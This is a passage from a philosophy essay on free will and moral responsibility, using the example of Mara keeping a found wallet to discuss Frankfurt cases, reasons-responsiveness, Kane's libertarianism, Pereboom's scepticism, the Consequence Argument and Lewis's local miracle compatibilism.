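Watson's proposal replaces higher-order desires with values, which are the principles and ends that a person would defend, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good life. A free agent can act on her values. To show how desires differ from values, Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but sees nothing good about doing it. This proposal handles the regress better because someone can reject one of her values only by relying on others, so she can't stand back from all of them at once.

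Watson's distinction doesn't help with the Mara who gives in, though. If she values honesty but gives in to temptation, she acts against her values, as the unwilling addict does. Watson admits in a footnote that his distinction doesn't by itself separate weakness of will from compulsion. The obvious difference is that she could have resisted and he couldn't, but we can't tell what she was able to do from how her motives fit together.

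### Seeing what is right

The psychopath is a problem for both theories because he may have no inner conflict. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Susan Wolf (1987) gives the example of JoJo, the favourite son of an evil and sadistic dictator, Jo the First. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side, takes him as a model, and grows up to send people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, his answer is an emphatic yes. He passes Frankfurt's test and Watson's, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently.

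Wolf denies that responsible people must have created their own deepest selves, which she thinks is impossible and which none of us has done. She thinks JoJo isn't responsible because he lacks sanity, in a special sense that includes the ability to know right from wrong. The rest of us didn't choose our values either, but we can recognise and correct the mistaken ones. She concludes that slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists may have been less than fully responsible, to the extent that their societies had made them unable to see what was wrong with their actions.

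David Faraci and David Shoemaker noticed that their students resisted Wolf's verdict and found it hard to believe that JoJo couldn't see that torture is wrong. So they ran an experiment, which they describe in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010). Each student read one version of the story and rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with 4 meaning "somewhat". The average was 5.8 when the story gave no information about JoJo's childhood, and 4.77 when he grew up under his father in a country entirely cut off from the outside world. Faraci and Shoemaker conclude that JoJo's case does not refute the view Wolf attacks, on which people are responsible for whatever expresses their real selves.

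That seems premature to me. The fall of about one point is what we'd expect if people treat a deprived moral education as a partial excuse. The story also never says that JoJo is unable to tell right from wrong, and Wolf's argument depends on that inability. A reader who assumes that anybody can see what is wrong with torture will blame him, which is consistent with Wolf's principle. But the study does show that Wolf can't simply appeal to what everyone thinks about the case.

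According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolf accepts a surprising consequence of her view, that blame requires the ability to do otherwise and praise doesn't. We wouldn't praise a woman any less for being too honest to keep the wallet, since the mere ability to act badly would add nothing worth having to her freedom. But if Mara was unable to see or do what was right, it would be unreasonable to blame her. Wolf's account of blame is therefore open to the Consequence Argument. She replies that only psychological determinism would take away the ability that blame requires, and that physics might fix every movement of Mara's body without any *psychological* law fixing what someone with her beliefs and desires will do. Many incompatibilists will find this unsatisfying, because if physics left only one future open, it is hard to see how the lack of a psychological law could have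 given Mara the ability to do otherwise.

### Responsibility without alternatives

A compatibilist could avoid this trouble by denying that blame requires alternatives, and Frankfurt had argued for this in 1969. In his example, Black wants Jones to shoot Smith but would prefer not to get involved. He secretly arranges to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones shows any sign of backing out. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems as guilty as if Black had made no such plan. Frankfurt's explanation, which Fischer quotes, is that we could subtract the circumstances that removed Jones's alternatives without changing what happened or why.

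Philosophers have written a great deal about examples of this kind, now known as Frankfurt cases. The main incompatibilist reply, due to David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet, is a dilemma. Black has to rely on some sign that comes before Jones decides. If the sign guarantees the decision, then in the story something prior determined Jones's decision, and no incompatibilist will agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, then Jones could still have decided against shooting after giving the sign, so he had an alternative after all.

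Some defenders accept that the decision is undetermined and change the sign that triggers Black's device. Suppose Mara is so fond of money that she could decide to return the wallet only if she first thought hard about the owner. Thinking about him wouldn't guarantee that she returned it, but the device will make her keep the wallet as soon as she thinks hard about him. She never does, and she keeps the wallet. She could have thought about him, but since the device would then have made her keep the wallet anyway, it is hard to see how that small alternative could be what makes her blameworthy. An incompatibilist may answer that the alternative is enough, because by thinking about the owner she would at least have avoided keeping the wallet *on her own*.

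John Martin Fischer defends a deterministic version instead. As Cohen explains in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, Fischer wants to show, without begging the question by assuming that the determined agent is responsible, that *if* determinism rules out responsibility, it doesn't do so by eliminating alternatives. He reasons that Black's presence also eliminates alternatives, yet seems to make no difference to anyone's guilt when Black doesn't intervene. Fischer's conclusion is more modest and better supported. It leaves open whether determinism excuses Mara because the causes of her action began before she was born.

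### The process that produces the action

Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory on this result in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which many philosophers regard as the leading work of contemporary compatibilism. They distinguish two kinds of control. Someone has *regulative control* over an action if she can do it and can also refrain. *Guidance control* depends only on how she does what she actually does, so she can have it even if she couldn't have refrained. For example, a learner driver might steer a dual-control car to the right when her instructor would have turned it right if she hadn't. The learner guides the car, although she couldn't have made it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough for responsibility.

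We can't find out whether Mara has it by asking what she would do if her reasons were different, because with Black standing by she would keep the wallet whatever her reasons were. So Fischer and Ravizza look at the *mechanism*, the process that leads to her action, such as ordinary deliberation, a reflex or an overwhelming craving. To test it, we hold the mechanism fixed, leave Black out, and vary the reasons. Fischer's early version required only that the mechanism would produce a different action in response to at least one good reason to act differently. This was too weak, because a thief who would return a wallet only if it smelled of garlic would pass. The mature version, moderate reasons-responsiveness, separates recognising reasons from acting on them.

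*Regular receptivity* requires the mechanism to recognise reasons, across a range of imagined situations, in a pattern that an outsider could understand and that has some basis in reality. If Mara saw a 500-euro fine as a good reason to return the wallet but a 1,000-euro fine as no reason at all, an outsider could not make sense of the pattern. Some of the reasons she recognises must also be moral. A psychopath fails this requirement if he really can't see another person's loss as a reason, and young children may fail it too.

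*Weak reactivity*, the requirement about acting on reasons, is much less strict than the one about recognising them. It is met if there is some possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza keep the standard low because a higher one would excuse the weak-willed. Someone who knows she should return a wallet, but would do so only if a policeman were standing beside her, is still to blame for keeping it.

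Mara passes both. She gave the stranger's relief some weight, though not enough, and she would have handed the wallet in if the risk of the fine had been slightly higher. None of this requires her deliberation to be uncaused. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that we want the connection between reasons and decisions to be highly reliable, and that a deterministic mechanism might provide that. It adds that incompatibilists typically accept that responsiveness to reasons is necessary but deny that it is enough.

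### Is it the same mechanism?

The most direct objection is to the low standard for reactivity. Alfred Mele describes a man, Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house for ten years. He won't even go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he badly wants to be there. He would run out if the house were on fire, so there is a reason on which he would act. Weak reactivity therefore appears to make him responsible for missing the wedding, which seems harsh.

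Fischer and Ravizza argue that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. Fred's case makes this hard to believe. They can also say that an extreme incentive may give someone extra energy or focus, and that a different mechanism is then at work. Fred's fear of the street kept him from the wedding, but on this view a different mechanism would operate in a fire. Fischer and Ravizza would then need to explain why the policeman at Mara's elbow doesn't also bring in a new mechanism. If he does, the weak-willed thief is excused after all. They have no general account of when two mechanisms are the same, and rely on our judgment about cases. In the case of the willing addict, the result depends on that judgment. If the mechanism is his craving, it responds to no reasons, but if it is his considered enthusiasm for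 the drug, it may respond to many.

One response, proposed by D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson in 2013, is to treat responsibility as a matter of degree, depending on how responsive the agent is, instead of drawing a single line. Fred would then be at most a little to blame, and Mara considerably more, which seems closer to what people would say.

Carolina Sartorio (2016) does not rely on mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks the actual causes of an action include more than philosophers had noticed, because the absence of reasons to act differently can be among them. Mara kept the wallet partly because she wanted the money and partly because no policeman was there. A compulsive thief would have taken it even with police present, so their absence isn't among the causes of the thief's act. This lets us describe Mara's sensitivity to reasons by listing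 what actually caused her action, without deciding what counts as the same mechanism in other situations. It also requires us to accept that absences can be causes, which many philosophers doubt.

Guidance control has one more condition, *ownership*. The mechanism must be the agent's own, and Fischer and Ravizza think she makes it her own by *taking responsibility* for it. She has to see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world, and accept that she is a fair target for reactive attitudes because of how she uses that power. This view of herself must also rest on appropriate evidence. Most people come to it as children, when their parents scold and thank them. Fischer uses the ownership condition to address cases of implanted motives, and Derk Pereboom discusses that use in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*.

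The ownership condition also has an awkward result. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza consider another of Mele's characters, Phil, a thoughtful man who has become a committed hard determinist. He doesn't think he is out of control, but he now regards moral responsibility as a very useful myth. Phil deliberates as well as before and recognises the same reasons. But if he no longer believes he deserves anyone's resentment, he doesn't seem to meet the ownership condition, and it looks as though his philosophical views could free him from blame for keeping Mara's wallet. Strawson's account handles this case more easily, because it requires only that a person be *capable* of guilt, whatever he thinks about its justification.

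## Why libertarians want undetermined choices, and what sceptics keep instead

Compatibilists place conditions on the process that produces an action, such as responsiveness to reasons or agreement between what a person does and what she values. Immanuel Kant argued in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that no such condition could be enough.

### Kant's turnspit

Kant rejects the idea that an action is free if its causes lie inside the agent. We say that a clock moves freely because nobody has to push its hands round. On his view, if our freedom consists only in being moved by our own ideas and desires, it is no more than the clock's. He calls the idea "a wretched subterfuge" and says such a will would have "nothing better than the freedom of a turnspit", a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once someone has wound it up.

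He argues that if every event follows necessarily from what came before it, then so does every action. The past is no longer in my power, so when I act, whatever makes me act is out of my power too. This is true even if the causes are thoughts, including thoughts produced by reason, because each thought arose from an earlier state of mind, and that state from an earlier one. On this view, Mara's comparison of the fine with the money is a mechanical process like the working of a clock, only more complicated.

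Kant's comparison with a turnspit is unfair in one respect, because a turnspit turns whether or not there is meat on it, while Mara would have handed the wallet in if the risk of a fine had been a little higher. Kant would say that this makes no difference, since her sensitivity to the fine also has past causes that were never in her power. Anyone who disagrees has to deny that controlling an action requires controlling its remote causes.

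Kant tried to reconcile freedom with an unbroken chain of causes. He thought that someone who knew all of a man's motives could calculate his conduct as certainly as an eclipse. But he also thought that time belongs only to the way things appear to us, and that the man as he is in himself stands outside it, where nothing precedes his will. A thief could therefore have refrained from stealing, even though the theft, as an event in time, had to happen. Kant admitted that this is hard to explain, and asked whether any other solution was easier. Most modern libertarians think one is, and look for undetermined choices within time.

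### Kane's businesswoman

The most developed attempt is Robert Kane's, which he summarises in *Free Will: New Directions for an Ancient Problem* (2008). Kane holds that a person is ultimately responsible for an action only if she is at least partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive for it. If Mara's greed was enough to make her keep the wallet, she is ultimately responsible for keeping it only if she did something earlier that helped to make her greedy. That earlier act may have had sufficient causes of its own, and she would have to be partly responsible for those too. The regress ends only if some acts in her life had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these *self-forming actions*.

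He doesn't need many undetermined choices. Mara could keep the wallet without hesitation and of her own free will, if earlier undetermined choices made her the sort of person who would.

Kane doesn't count every undetermined act as self-forming. In his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, a book he wrote with Fischer, Pereboom and Vargas, he describes an assassin who is set on killing the prime minister. An undetermined event in the assassin's nerves might make his arm jerk, so that he misses by accident. Kane wants agents to be able to choose either option on purpose and for reasons, so their wills can't already be set when they choose.

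Kane's example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to call for help, as her conscience requires, and going on out of ambition. Kane suggests that a conflict like this stirs up chaos in the brain, making it sensitive to tiny indeterminacies in the neurons. He pictures two networks of neurons, one carrying her moral reasons and the other her ambitious ones, each creating noise that obstructs the other. Whichever network first reaches a threshold settles her choice, which is undetermined until then. Whether she stops or goes on, she acts for reasons she holds.

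Kane accepts that only science can show whether brains work like this. Even if they did, it would still be hard to see how an undetermined choice could be under anybody's control.

### Rewinding the world

Peter van Inwagen gave this difficulty its best-known form. His agent, Alice, is deciding whether to lie, and nothing in the past or the laws of nature determines what she will do. She lies. Now suppose that God returns the universe to the moment before her decision and lets events run on again, many times. In the figures Buchak supplies in *Free Acts and Chance*, Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. The proportion seems to be settling at 30 per cent, so there was a 30 per cent chance that she would lie in any replay, and also in the original case. But then her lying seems no more up to her than the fall of a biased coin. In a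 passage quoted by McCall and Lowe, van Inwagen asks how anyone could determine the outcome of a process that is a matter of objective chance.

Van Inwagen nevertheless believes that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, so he concludes that free will is a mystery.

Buchak objects to the first step. We expect a coin's results to settle because of the law of large numbers, which applies only to events with a fixed probability. Whether Alice's lie has one is the point in dispute. She might lie once, then tell the truth nine times, then lie 90 times, then tell the truth 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would keep swinging between about one eleventh and ten elevenths, and nothing in van Inwagen's story makes this unlikely.

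The objection is sound, but Kane can't make much use of it, because he puts the indeterminism in noisy neurons and describes the businesswoman as succeeding despite a probability of failure. He has to accept that her choice may have a definite probability and deny that this makes it unfree.

Kane argues for this with cases in which chance plainly doesn't excuse. A husband, furious with his wife, brings his arm down on her favourite glass table. Some indeterminacy in his nerves leaves it open whether the blow will be hard enough to break it. The table breaks, and he is responsible because he succeeded in doing what he was trying to do. Kane then extends this to the businesswoman, who is trying to make the moral choice and also trying to make the selfish one. Whichever she makes, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do. The indeterminacy is a feature of the effort itself,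 which lasts until she has chosen, so chance doesn't take over when her effort ends.

Kane concedes that indeterminism reduces an agent's control over each of the two things she is trying to do. But he thinks she needs this obstacle, because it comes from a competing motive, and without that motive she couldn't rationally have chosen otherwise. He borrows Kant's image of a bird that wishes there were no air to slow it down, though without air it couldn't fly at all.

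The husband's case shows that an action can be undetermined and still be someone's fault, but it doesn't show what Kane most needs. The husband wanted only one thing, and we blame him for wanting it and acting on it. The businesswoman was trying both to stop and to walk on, so her trying can't explain why she deserves praise rather than blame. If she stops in this world and walks on in a replay, nothing differs between the two cases until the choice itself. Kane says that she makes one set of reasons prevail by deciding. That describes what happens in each case, but it identifies nothing she did in one and not the other except the choice we wanted to explain.

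Another reply, which Shabo attributes to Laura Ekstrom in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, is that van Inwagen's argument equivocates on "chance". An event can be a matter of chance because its probability was less than one, or because it happened without any purpose. Undetermined choices are a matter of chance in the first sense, but only chance in the second sense clearly excludes freedom.

Shabo answers with an argument that doesn't use the word. Clara is deciding whether to accept a bet. Scientists have secretly put a device in her head that works half the time. When it works, it scrambles her deliberation and makes the two decisions equally probable. When it fails, they happen to be equally probable anyway. Nobody thinks that Clara's decision is up to her when the device makes it random, so Shabo challenges libertarians to explain what makes it up to her when the device fails. Kane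 could reply that the device adds noise from outside, while the noise in the businesswoman's head comes from her own conflicting desires. That difference makes the choice more clearly hers, but it is less clear that it gives her any more say over which way the choice goes.

### Chance before the decision

Dennett, though a compatibilist, suggested a better place for chance in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978). In the first stage of his model, a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind. In the second, the agent throws out the irrelevant ones and weighs the rest, and her decision follows from the weighing.

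Mara, for example, valued keeping the wallet at 100 and returning it at 40. Suppose it might or might not occur to her that the 300 euros could be somebody's rent, and that this thought would add 70 to the value of returning the wallet. If the thought comes, returning it is worth 110 and she hands it in; otherwise she keeps it. Both futures are open until the thoughts stop coming. If God rewound the world, she would act differently on different replays, and we could explain each action by what she had in mind.

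This model gives libertarians an open future and a choice that isn't random. But once the thoughts have come, only one decision can follow, and Mara didn't control which thoughts came. If she keeps the wallet because she never thought of the rent, we'd be more inclined to call her unlucky than free. She could decide to think for longer, but that decision would depend on what had occurred to her so far. Kane wants her to be able to decide either way at the moment of choice, given the same thoughts, and this model rules that out.

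It's also hard to see what *genuine* chance adds to the model. A computer's random-number routine is usually deterministic, and a brain that shuffled its considerations in a similar way would deliberate just as well. Dennett claimed only that if indeterminism belongs anywhere, it belongs where the model puts it, so he could consistently think that nobody needs it.

### The agent as a cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* distinguishes three kinds of theory. Kane's is event-causal because it takes the causes of a choice to be events, such as the businesswoman's having certain reasons. Noncausal theorists, including Carl Ginet, think that a free choice needs no cause. Agent-causal theorists, such as Timothy O'Connor, think that the *person* causes it. On their view, a full list of the events in Mara's mind before her decision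 leaves out one of the decision's causes, Mara herself. They think she is a lasting thing, not an event, and can start a chain of events without any earlier event making her do so.

On this view, the unscrambled decision is up to Clara because she causes it, which directly answers Shabo's challenge. Van Inwagen thought this answer didn't help, and he aimed the rewinding argument at agent causation in particular. If Alice herself causes a lie in 30 per cent of the replays, it still looks like chance that she does so in this one. Buchak's objection is more useful here, since agent-causal theorists can say that what a person causes has no probability in advance. Kane complains that these theorists, like Kant, explain freedom by adding an "extra factor" to nature that is as mysterious as what it was supposed to explain.

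The sceptic Derk Pereboom grants that agent causation might supply the control that basic desert requires, but he thinks it conflicts with our best physics. Suppose the laws of physics give a 30 per cent probability to the movements of Alice's body that make up a lie. Over many such cases, people who are free to cause either outcome would have to lie about 30 per cent of the time to match the laws, although nothing makes them do so. That would be an extraordinary coincidence. If their choices didn't match, physicists would be wrong about what happens in brains, and there is no independent evidence that they are. Buchak thinks physics may not assign such probabilities to human acts, but she doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

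### A fork in the mind

The neuroscientist Tononi, with Albantakis and colleagues (2022), also insists that the person is the real cause, but doesn't rely on indeterminism. *Only what exists can cause* derives their "intrinsic powers view" from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, something exists *for itself*, and not merely for an observer, if its parts affect one another in such a way that the whole can't be reduced to separate parts. This irreducibility is measured by φ. A conscious experience corresponds to the set of units in the brain with the highest φ, and the parts of such a whole don't exist in addition to it. Since only what exists can cause, on this view Mara's reasons, not her neurons, cause her decision.

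A scientist could still predict her decision from her neurons, but Tononi and colleagues distinguish prediction from causation. If one push sets off two parallel rows of dominoes, you can predict the fall of a domino in one row from the fall of its twin in the other, but one fall doesn't cause the other.

They disagree with libertarians about alternatives. They argue that freedom requires a person to be conscious of several options (a fork in the mind), but doesn't require that more than one of them could actually happen (a fork in the road). A driver who follows an empty highway as if on autopilot isn't exercising free will, even if some quantum event could have sent the car another way. They think free will needs a high degree of determinism, so that reasons reliably produce decisions. Indeterminism matters to them only in the long run, because it means the future isn't already fixed and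 people can help to shape it.

On Tononi and colleagues' view, McCarthy's tic-tac-toe program would be no more of a chooser than the lookup table. They describe a system of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The two do the same thing, but the four gates form a single irreducible whole, while φ for the computer as a whole is zero. The computer breaks up into parts, such as its clock and memory registers, whose own causal structure would be the same whatever it was simulating. So it doesn't exist as one thing, and can't cause anything as one thing. A computer that simulated Mara's brain perfectly would go through every step of her comparison without making a decision, because there would be nobody there to make it.

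McCarthy and Drescher treat choosing like adding, which anything does if it carries out the steps. Tononi and colleagues treat it more like being in pain, so a description of the steps leaves out the one who undergoes them. Which comparison is better depends on whether choice requires consciousness and whether integrated information theory is the right account of consciousness. Tononi and colleagues propose testing whether voluntary movements, unlike reflexes, begin in the part of the brain where φ is highest. A positive result would be good evidence for the theory. But it would also fit the ordinary view that the neurons in that region caused the movement, so the claim that the person caused it, rather than the neurons, would still depend on the philosophical premises.

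### What sceptics keep

Pereboom argues in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, summarised by Caruso (2014), that every attempt to secure basic desert has failed. Against theories like Kane's, he raises the "disappearing agent" objection: if everything about the businesswoman leaves both choices open, nothing about her settles which one occurs. He thinks noncausal theorists either bring causation in under another name or leave the agent without control. He rejects compatibilism because of a series of manipulation cases, discussed later with Galen Strawson's argument that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything. Having rejected all these theories, he accepts hard incompatibilism.

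Caruso reports that Pereboom regards his scepticism as wholly compatible with rational deliberation. Pereboom can accept that Mara's weighing of her options caused her to keep the wallet, and he thinks we can still judge that what she did was wrong. He rejects basic desert but keeps answerability, which has three forward-looking aims.

One aim that sceptics keep is protection. We may confine someone who carries a dangerous infection, although nobody thinks he deserves it, and Pereboom believes that we may detain a violent criminal on the same grounds. We may not treat the carrier more harshly than safety requires, and we owe him care while we hold him. The same limits apply to the criminal, so a prison designed to make people suffer would be wrong.

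Mara is not very dangerous, so the other aims suit her better. Moral formation means getting her to see what was wrong with her action, so that she acts better next time. The owner can tell her what losing the money was like, and if she comes to feel guilty enough, she will choose differently the next time she compares her options. Sceptics therefore need deliberation to guide action, since criticism works by changing what people weigh. Reconciliation means that she apologises and returns the money, and the owner stops holding it against her. Pereboom thinks that disappointment and sorrow can largely replace resentment here, without implying that she deserves to be hurt.

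Compatibilists can reply that the sceptic has kept most of what responsibility is, including a version of nearly everything we do when we hold Mara responsible. The sceptic also has to decide whom to treat this way, and answerability requires much the same responsiveness to reasons as Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. Dennett and Vargas can go further and keep the word "deserve". A footballer who handles the ball deserves to concede a free kick, and the rule that makes this true exists because it makes the game better.

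How much this reply achieves depends on which compatibilist gives it. If desert is only a matter of useful rules, the sceptics have given up little except a word, though they may fairly answer that the word has helped to justify a great deal of cruelty. But many compatibilists think that Mara's desert is basic, and they can't say that the sceptics have kept most of what matters, because the sceptics deny basic desert. These compatibilists and the sceptics disagree about the harmless murderer in Julius's second essay, whom nobody could gain anything by punishing. Pereboom can say that what she did was terrible and that she ought to face it and change, but not that she deserves to suffer for it.

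## Whether a determined agent could have done otherwise

Anyone who thinks that Mara deserves blame, or merely that she ought to have handed the wallet in, seems to assume that she was able to. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is the best-known attempt to show that she wasn't able to if determinism is true. Carl Ginet published a version in 1966, and van Inwagen later gave the argument the form that most philosophers discuss.

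### The Consequence Argument

If determinism is true, Mara's keeping the wallet is a consequence of the laws of nature and events that took place before there were any people. Neither the laws nor those events were up to her, so their consequences, including her keeping the wallet, weren't up to her either.

The last step assumes that someone who has no power over a fact also has no power over whatever follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a poker game. Diamond Jim holds two pairs, and Calamity Sam draws a straight flush. Jim has no power over Sam's draw or over the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power over the fact that Sam's hand beats his.

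Van Inwagen turned this idea into a rule of inference, as Hausmann (2025) explains in *How to Make Beta Better*. Let Np mean "p is true, and no one has or ever had a choice about it". Let □p mean that p is necessarily true, and let the arrow stand for "if ... then". Van Inwagen's two rules are:

```
Alpha:  from □p, infer Np
Beta:   from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq
```

Alpha is hard to dispute, since nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. Beta is the inference used in the poker example. Let P0 be a complete description of the world at some moment before the first human being existed, L be all the laws of nature, and P be the statement that Mara keeps the wallet.

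```
1. □((P0 & L) → P)     from determinism
2. □(P0 → (L → P))     from 1
3. N(P0 → (L → P))     from 2, by Alpha
4. N(P0)               premise
5. N(L → P)            from 3 and 4, by Beta
6. N(L)                premise
7. N(P)                from 5 and 6, by Beta
```

Line 1 applies determinism to Mara's case, so that the past and the laws together entail that she keeps the wallet. Line 2 is the same claim rearranged, and by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Line 4 is the premise that nobody has ever had a choice about the remote past. P0 has to describe a time before there were people, because people were making choices at later times, such as 1900. Beta then yields line 5, that nobody has a choice about the fact that if the laws hold, Mara keeps the wallet. Line 6 is the premise that nobody has a choice about the laws, and a second use of Beta gives the conclusion. Since P could be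 any truth, the argument, if it works, shows that in a deterministic world nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

Van Inwagen needs N because the argument would be fallacious without it. We can't conclude that Mara *necessarily* keeps the wallet just because her keeping it follows necessarily from the past and the laws. That would be like arguing that it must rain tomorrow because, necessarily, if it's true that it will rain, then it will. The past and the laws could logically have been different. They are fixed only in the sense that nobody can do anything about them, and Beta has to show that Mara's keeping the wallet is fixed in the same sense.

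### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. They first pointed out that Alpha and Beta together imply agglomeration, the principle that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that truth, and applying Beta twice yields agglomeration.

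Suppose I have a fair coin that I could toss but don't. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. It does not land tails, and nobody had a choice about that either. Agglomeration then implies that nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But I did have a choice, since I could have tossed it. Agglomeration is therefore false, and since Alpha looks secure, the fault must lie in Beta.

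Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the meaning of N. In the new version, Np means that p is true and that nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, p *might* have been false. The coin is then no longer a counterexample. If I had tossed it, it might have landed heads, so N no longer applies to "the coin does not land heads".

Van Inwagen was less confident of the new Beta than of the old one, but Hausmann proves that it is valid. Suppose that p would still be true whatever anyone did, out of all the things they are able to do, and that the same holds for "if p, then q". Then for any action that anyone is able to perform, both would still be true if they performed it, and so q would be true as well. The proof needs little more than the principle that if certain things would be true in some circumstance, whatever follows from them would be true there too.

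Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield proposed a different repair that keeps the old N but allows the inference only when q follows *necessarily* from p. As Uzquiano explains in the course notes *The Consequence Argument*, this blocks the proof of agglomeration, because "if p, then p and q" is not a necessary truth. The argument's only premise is then that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together.

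The argument now has a valid form, so compatibilists have to reject one of its premises. The repair makes this easier, because the premise about the past is now that nobody is able to do anything such that, if they did it, the past might have been different. That is easier to deny than "Nobody can change the past", which is close to undeniable. Benjamin Schnieder has complained that much of the argument's force comes from how plausible its premises sound in ordinary language, and that a technical reading may lose this. Hausmann leaves open whether the premises are true in the new sense.

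### "She would have, if she had chosen to"

An older compatibilist reply is the conditional analysis of "could", which goes back to Hume. G. E. Moore defended a version of it in 1912, and A. J. Ayer did so in 1954. On this view, to say that Mara could have handed the wallet in is just to say that she *would* have handed it in if she had chosen to. This claim is true of Mara and false of someone whose hands are tied. It is compatible with determinism because, even in a deterministic world, it can be true that a different choice would have led to a different action.

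If the analysis is right, the original Beta fails again. Nobody would succeed in changing the remote past or the laws if they chose to, so both premises are true. But Mara would have succeeded in returning the wallet if she had chosen to, so the conclusion is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incompatibilists replied that Beta was more plausible than any compatibilist account of ability. That looked like a stand-off, but the conditional analysis has a problem that doesn't depend on determinism.

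Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. On her sixteenth birthday her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one, and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond one, she would have done so, because she was physically able to and wanting to would have meant she didn't have the condition. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she could have picked it up, but she couldn't, because she was unable to want to.

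Roderick Chisholm and van Inwagen raised this kind of objection, and few compatibilists now defend the simple analysis. David Lewis, a compatibilist, collected other counterexamples in notes published after his death as *Outline of "Nihil Obstat"* (2020). Someone with a stammer may be able to say a sentence fluently as long as he doesn't try too hard, so he has the ability even though he would fail if he tried. A footballer who kicked 109 goals last season and narrowly missed 60 times doesn't lose his ability when bad luck makes him miss. The conditional can therefore be true of someone who lacks an ability and false of someone who has it.

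The obvious repair is to also require that the person could have *chosen* differently. This gives the right answer about Danielle, but it uses the word "could", which the analysis was meant to explain, and incompatibilists will say that a determined Mara couldn't have chosen differently either. In reply, a compatibilist has to explain why Danielle's inability to want the blond dog takes away an option, while the causes that led Mara to want the money don't.

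### Does Danielle also defeat "could" as reachability?

Yudkowsky's account, in which a planner labels reachable actions as ones it "could" take, faces the same difficulty. He takes "I could" to be short for "I could, if I wanted", so by his standard Danielle could pick up the blond puppy. She knows which movements would do it, and a planner in her place would list the action before comparing it with the alternative.

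One might reply that Danielle's condition removes the blond puppy from the list before she compares anything. McCarthy noticed that people often discard options with obviously bad consequences early on, and that this is why someone says, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't." If a person can do only what is left on the list, Danielle really can't pick up the blond puppy. But then a thief so used to stealing that he never thinks of returning a wallet can't return one, and most of us wouldn't accept that as an excuse.

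So the case defeats reachability as an account of the ability that matters for blame, whichever stage of the search we look at, but not as an account of deliberation. Yudkowsky's main point was that a planner has to treat several actions as available before it can select one, and that remains true of Danielle if she considers both puppies. But there is one puppy she has no way of coming to prefer, and a list of the actions she treats as available doesn't record that.

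Perhaps, then, people use "can" in several senses. Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed an account on which "can" means "is compatible with the relevant facts", and the relevant facts vary with the conversation. An Estonian can speak Finnish in the sense that she would pick it up quickly, but not in the sense that she could work as an interpreter now. Compatibilists might be considering only facts about Mara and her surroundings, while incompatibilists include the entire past and all the laws, in which case both could be right.

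Van Inwagen rejects this diagnosis. He says both sides use "able" as ordinary speakers do when they are deciding what to do and believe that each option is open to them. He names Lewis as his example of an opponent and insists that one of them must be wrong.

### Lewis: a law would have been broken

Lewis replied to van Inwagen in 1981 in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* Suppose again that determinism is true and that Mara kept the wallet. The actual laws and past guaranteed that she would keep it, so if she had handed it in, either the laws or the past would have been different. On Lewis's reading, van Inwagen argues that anyone who credits her with the ordinary ability to hand in a wallet must also credit her with the incredible ability to change the laws or the past.

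Lewis answers that this confuses two abilities. The weak one is the ability to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken. The strong one is the ability to do something that would itself break a law, or would cause an event that did. Lewis thinks that a determined agent has the weak ability whenever she could have acted differently, and that nobody has the strong one.

The distinction depends on how we imagine things having gone differently. Beebee's *Local Miracle Compatibilism* (2003) explains Lewis's method by asking what would have happened if someone who in fact stayed at her desk had been at the pub ten minutes later. We could imagine that she sits at her desk for 9 minutes and 59.9 seconds, then vanishes and reappears in the pub doorway. Or we could imagine that after five minutes a few extra neurons fire, she suddenly wants a beer, and she walks there in the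 usual way. Both stories depart from the actual laws, but the second departs much less, so on Lewis's theory it describes what would have happened.

In Mara's case, if she had handed the wallet in, everything would have been the same until shortly before she decided. A few neurons that didn't actually fire would then have fired, and the thought of the stranger would have weighed more with her. From then on, events would have followed the actual laws. This small miracle would have come before her act, so the act wouldn't have broken a law or caused one to be broken. By contrast, an ability to throw the wallet back to its owner faster than light would be a strong one.

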